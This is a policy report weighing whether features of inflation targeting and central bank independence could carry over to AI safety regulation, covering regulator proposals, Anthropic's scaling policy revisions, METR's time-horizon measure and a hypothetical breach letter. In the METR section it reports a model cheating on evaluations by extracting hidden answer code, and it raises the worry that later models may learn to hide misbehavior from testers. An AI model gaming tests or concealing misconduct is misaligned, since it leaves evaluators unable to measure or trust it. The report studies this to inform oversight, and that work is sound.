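In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman called for a "technoprudential" mandate to reduce the risks that AI poses to global stability without stifling innovation. Their model was the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate their responses. Their proposed Geotechnology Stability Board would do the same for AI, and could take down a dangerous AI model or direct national authorities to do so. *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), from Bremmer's consulting firm Eurasia Group, lists central banks among the models for the board. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* compares the board's job to what financial authorities do with monetary policy.

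That comparison is loose, because the board would have no numerical target. Its mandate would be much closer to that of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) describes financial bodies of this kind as "operating largely above normal politics", which is hard to reconcile with John Healey's letter pressing that committee on bank capital.

The other proposal applies central bank independence inside AI companies. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) contrasted the Federal Reserve's staggered 14-year terms, protection against dismissal and own source of income with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership chose the group's members, who changed every year and had no protection from removal, yet the board depended on them for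 information about risks. Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments, members to have secure positions, and the company to set aside safety funding that did not depend on its growth. He still thought outside regulation would be necessary.

Ben Bernanke, who helped name constrained discretion, has joined a body of this kind. In 2026 Anthropic announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. They are independent of its investors, but no elected official sets their goal and there is no standard for judging whether they have missed it.

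The American proposal with the most support in 2026 was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) rather than on a central bank. FINRA is a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Lawfare, Google adopted this structure in its June proposal for federal AI rules, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted the leading AI companies to pay for the body and independent experts to sit on its board. Industry money would spare it yearly budget fights in Congress, but would also make it depend on the firms it oversees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, raises that conflict and the question of whether the body would have guaranteed access to models or need each company's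 permission.

None of these proposals goes through the features of inflation targeting one by one, so the judgements below about which would transfer are this report's own inferences.

### Measuring the goal

Four conditions help inflation targeting work:

- Somebody other than the central bank measures the goal every month.
- The bank has hundreds of chances to hit or miss it.
- The bank can correct a miss.
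- People know in which direction the bank is likely to be tempted.

The closest thing AI has to a published index is probably the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests models. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the length of task the model completes half the time.

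In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
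|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of METR's three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. A much smaller gap between New Zealand's two measures of inflation in 1995 raised the question of who should define the target. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

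METR was also less independent than a statistics office. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR said it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A harder problem is that a low measured rate of misbehavior may be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Central banks don't have to consider this possibility when they see an inflation figure of 2%.

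Even an accurate time horizon would measure only a model's ability, while the danger also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. Tests for a particular danger can be inconclusive or slow. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more capable models were available before the trials finished. AI therefore falls short on measurement, the requirement that inflation meets most easily.

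### Repetition and repair

AI regulators would see many releases but few or no catastrophes. Suppose a body has overseen 60 releases without a disaster. The chance of that record would be 94% if each release carried a 0.1% risk of disaster, 55% if the risk were 1%, and still about one in twenty if it were 5%. As with the Financial Policy Committee, a clean record would prove little, and newer models may be more dangerous than the 60 the body has overseen.

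Smaller failures happen more often and are more informative. A body can track how many tests it completed, how many flaws it found, how quickly developers fixed them, and how many incidents companies reported late. These measures would provide repeated observations, although none of them measures the final goal.

Some failures are also easy to repair, like the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day. But a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and nobody can undo the deaths from a weapon that a model helped make. Bremmer and Suleyman argue for preventing such harms because they may be irreversible. By contrast, Mishkin and Westelius can treat occasional misses of an inflation target as normal only because the central bank can bring inflation back.

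### Anthropic's pledge and the direction of temptation

A developer has a reason to release a model too early. Anthropic tried to limit this temptation in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. If a model approached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year. Anthropic will delay such a model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has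 not yet matched them.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had shifted their focus toward competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and the company cited a finding by RAND, a research organization, that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic's main argument was that total risk depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stopped while others continued might leave the world less safe.

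In this invented example, two developers each choose whether to pause, and the result for each depends heavily on the other's choice. The figures are losses that combine the risk of catastrophe with the business each company gains or loses.

| | Loss to A | Loss to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10 | 10 |
| A pauses, B continues | 13 | 5 |
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |

Both developers are best off if both pause, and then neither gains by starting again, because its loss would rise from 4 to 5. But a developer that expects its rival to continue does better to continue as well, so a public body may only need to assure each developer that the other has stopped. If the rewards of getting ahead were larger, so that B's loss in the middle row was 3, each would continue even if it expected the other to pause, and the public body would have to be able to enforce the pause.

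Competition tempts an AI developer to break its safety promises, so a promise that binds only one developer is weak. A limit that applied to all developers at once would be much easier to keep. This differs from Kydland and Prescott's problem, in which a central bank wants to break its promise because workers have already relied on it.

Williams and Freund give a less flattering account in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A footnote to the pledge, widened in the second version, also allowed the company to loosen its safeguards if rivals were not taking similar precautions. Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pledge made the release of dangerously risky models more likely,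 but concluded that honesty was better than a commitment the company would not follow, and noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought the company had broken its word.

Either way, the case supports a limit that developers cannot rewrite. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Some revisions may be improvements, but outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that its author can change every month. By contrast, Brazil's government must wait three years before changing its central bank's target.

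It is harder to predict which way the public body itself will be tempted. Ministers who want growth may press it to approve models quickly, while officials may be too cautious because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for a useful product that never appeared. Athey and colleagues' fixed cap suits a steady pull in one direction, which describes the developers well but not necessarily the regulator.

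### Judging the features

| Feature | Does it transfer? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set by elected officials | Yes | An order of priorities in place of a number |
| Free choice of means | Mostly | A few actions forbidden outright |
| Numerical band | Not for risk itself | A one-sided limit on something countable |
| Automatic public explanation | Yes | A new trigger and a review of past decisions |
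| Secure tenure | Yes | Other protections where courts reject it |
| Published votes | With changes | Delays for dangerous details |
| Open override | With changes | Harder to loosen a decision than to tighten it |
| Regular review | With changes | More frequent, and by outsiders |

Elected officials should set the goal, because deciding how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits is not a technical question. Paul Tucker, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that economics alone cannot justify the place of independent central banks in a democracy. Technical expertise alone cannot justify the place of an independent AI safety body either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a similar division of work, in which the federal government would set minimum standards for adequate safety, developers would write their own frameworks, and independent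 assessors would check them.

The word "adequate" leaves a lot of discretion to whoever applies it. Legislators could narrow that discretion by ranking their aims, as Parliament did for the Bank of England. They should also expect to revise the wording. Archer and Levin (2018) argued in *Robust Design Principles for Monetary Policy Committees* that even the objectives of monetary policy cannot be adequately captured in a fixed legal mandate.

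Like central bankers, AI safety specialists need to be free to choose their own tools, because they learn things that nobody could have written into a law beforehand. In 2024 Anthropic stopped having its board approve tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. But this freedom is of little use to a body that has no tools to choose from. A central bank can raise its interest rate without a commercial bank's permission, whereas a testing institute that cannot delay a release has to persuade the company to do so.

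The numerical band is the feature least suited to an AI safety body. Inflation one point above target is roughly as bad as inflation one point below, so a central bank can aim for the middle. Suppose a safety body must decide how many weeks of testing to require, and its best estimate of the time needed is 8 weeks, with a standard deviation of 2. If each week of too little testing is as bad as each week of too much, it should require 8 weeks. If each week of too little testing is 99 times as bad, it should add time until the chance of having required too little is 1%, which means 12.7 weeks if the distribution is normal.

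If the standard deviation doubles to 4 weeks, the answer rises to 17.3 weeks, while if both kinds of error were equally bad it would still be 8. More uncertainty therefore justifies more caution when one kind of error is catastrophic, but a symmetric band would treat too much caution and too little as equal failures. The figure of 99 is invented, and people who disagree about AI would disagree mostly about that number.

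An automatic public explanation would transfer well. The closest existing version is the Risk Report that Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months. It must set out the evidence on each danger, the safeguards, the overall level of risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. It must also review past decisions to use certain powerful models internally and discuss whether they still look reasonable given later information, which Andrew Bailey's letters do not have to do for his past decisions.

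But a company's report on itself is a weak substitute for one from a public body. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The company must obtain an outside review only if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions, and Anthropic's own officers, board and trust decide whether a report meets those conditions. When a review takes place, the company asks for public comments within 30 days, a deadline that a government could copy.

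AI safety officials would need secure tenure at least as much as central bankers do, because they would be telling powerful companies and their political allies to wait. Turkey's experience shows that a governor's letter means little when the governor can lose the job within weeks. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 rulings, an American AI agency could probably not give its leaders the protection that the Federal Reserve's leaders have. A private body under federal supervision might protect its staff by contract, but that would bring back the conflict over industry funding. Archer and Levin add that statutory protection is not enough in any country, because later governments can repeal it, and that independence lasts only with broad public support.

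Published votes would show which members had favored or opposed releasing a model that later caused harm. They would also make it easier for companies and ministers to target members, who would therefore need secure tenure. Some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting around a safeguard, so the body could publish the vote at once and the technical reasons after the developer had fixed the flaw. Members could also publish forecasts that can be checked within months, such as how many serious flaws testers will find in the next ten models. This would give outsiders repeated evidence of members' judgment, which rare catastrophes cannot provide.

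Governments already intervene in AI releases, but not through an open override. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. A rule like New Zealand's, which required a published order with a time limit, would let the public see who had intervened and for how long.

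An AI version of the override should be harder to use for releasing a model than for delaying one. If a minister delays a model that the body would have allowed, a later minister can still release it. If a minister releases a model that the body wanted to stop, the decision may be permanent. So an override in favor of release should need the legislature's approval, and it should not be available for publishing a model's weights. Dovis and colleagues' model of consent suggests that approval from another minister who also wants growth would add little.

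An AI safety body could also use regular reviews, but at shorter intervals. Archer and Levin warned that politicians who have no orderly part in periodic strategic choices may turn to disruptive legal changes or informal pressure. A five-year cycle suits monetary policy but would be slow for AI. According to Anthropic's account of its own policy, language models were essentially chat programs in 2023, and by early 2026 they could use computers and carry out multi-step tasks. The limits could reasonably be reviewed every year and the goal less often. Any loosening of a limit should take effect only after a year's notice, so that a government can't relax it just after a miss, while a tightening could apply at once.

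### A hypothetical breach and the reply

Suppose a legislature creates an AI safety authority and expects it to test at least 90% of frontier releases before deployment, measured over the previous twelve months. The national audit office calculates the figure every quarter. A release counts as tested only if the authority had full access for 20 working days and sent its findings to the developer before launch. Developers release ten models a quarter, and until the spring the authority has missed one each quarter.

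| Quarter | Untested releases, out of 10 | Share tested over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | 1 | 90% |
| October to December | 1 | 90% |
| January to March | 1 | 90% |
| April to June | 3 | 85% |
| July to September | 0 | 87.5% |
| October to December | 0 | 90% |

The breach occurs in June. The authority's head then has 30 days to publish a letter that covers:

- which releases went untested, and why
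- what the authority has found by testing those models since launch
- whether its own earlier decisions were sensible given what it knew at the time
- what it will do, and by what date the share will be back at 90%
- what it gave up by choosing this plan over a faster one

The letter covers all six untested releases in the twelve months. One developer gave only four days' notice of three of them. The authority's cyberattack specialists were busy when two others came out, and the developer of the last had classified it as a minor update. Tests after launch found a serious flaw in one of the six, which the developer fixed in nine days. The head admits that the authority had known since January that it was short of specialists and should have borrowed some from another agency. She promises to test every new release and to return to 90% by the end of December, the earliest date mathematically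 possible.

Unlike a British Chancellor, the minister must wait at least three weeks before replying, so that outside experts can comment first. He must then accept or reject the date, and either follow each recommendation or explain why not. In this case he accepts December and pays for more testers, but refuses to seek a law requiring 20 working days' notice because he says it would delay urgent security fixes. Legislators can then ask him why an exception for such fixes would not be enough.

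If one more release went untested in the autumn, the December figure would be 87.5%. The authority would have to write another letter, attach an independent review of its decisions, and appear before a legislative committee. These added requirements are meant to avoid the problem in Britain, where the procedure is the same for the tenth letter as for the first.

The measure would be easy to game. Goodhart's law, named after the former Bank of England adviser Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The authority could test 20 small, harmless models and count them as frontier releases. It would then have tested 54 of 60 releases, or 90%, and no letter would be due. It could also shorten its tests, if it had any say in what counted as a test.

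Developers could keep models out of the measure by calling a new model an update, describing a wide release as a preview, or lobbying for a definition of "frontier" that excluded their products. They could also keep a powerful model for internal use. That would defeat the purpose of the measure, since the agents that attacked outside organizations in 2026 did so during tests. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internally used models, and a public measure would have to as well.

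Some of these problems have simple remedies. The legislature could define the terms, the audit office could repeat a random sample of the tests, and any untested release of one of the most capable models could require a letter, whatever the percentage tested. Even then, the authority could test every model and find serious dangers, and companies could still release the models. A second measure, the share of serious flaws that developers fixed before launch, would help, but it would give testers a reason to call fewer flaws serious. This design makes the authority answer for its work, but it cannot show that the public is safe.

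### The case for firm prohibitions

If measurement is so poor and some mistakes are permanent, a legislature might do better to ban the most dangerous activities than to give anyone discretion over them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used, and the law would ban research that advanced toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators with power over models above set computing thresholds.

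The theory of delegation supports this position. In Athey and colleagues' model, an agent should have no discretion when temptation is severe relative to the value of its private information. This may be true of AI, because the commercial rewards are enormous and even METR could not say within a factor of 20 what one AI model could do. A computing limit applies to everyone, so it also deals with the competitive problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. It is easier to enforce, since an inspector can count chips more reliably than anybody can judge whether a model is adequately safe.

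The proposal itself concedes that advances in AI capabilities or development methods would make it less effective. If researchers learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations, developers can obey the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent. Switzerland's money target failed for a similar reason in the late 1980s, when a new payment system reduced the deposits that banks needed. A limit set low enough to stay safe for years would also stop a good deal of harmless work.

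*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term and building up the government's capacity. It argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing progress. This approach is good where governments would have time to use that capacity, but much weaker against a danger that appears suddenly. Governments may also find it harder to impose a limit after companies have invested expecting none.

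Athey and colleagues constrain a central bank in ordinary times and accept an escape clause for rare emergencies. An AI safety body would probably need the reverse, with wide discretion over ordinary releases and absolute bans on a few irreversible acts. The banned acts should be ones that an inspector can observe, such as publishing the weights of a frontier model before independent testing. A ban on models that "could help to build a biological weapon" would have the ambiguity that Anthropic described.

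Limits on computing power would work better as triggers for closer inspection than as the only barrier, because a slightly wrong trigger does less damage than a slightly wrong ban. The body could lower the trigger on its own as training methods improved, but would need the legislature's consent to raise it.
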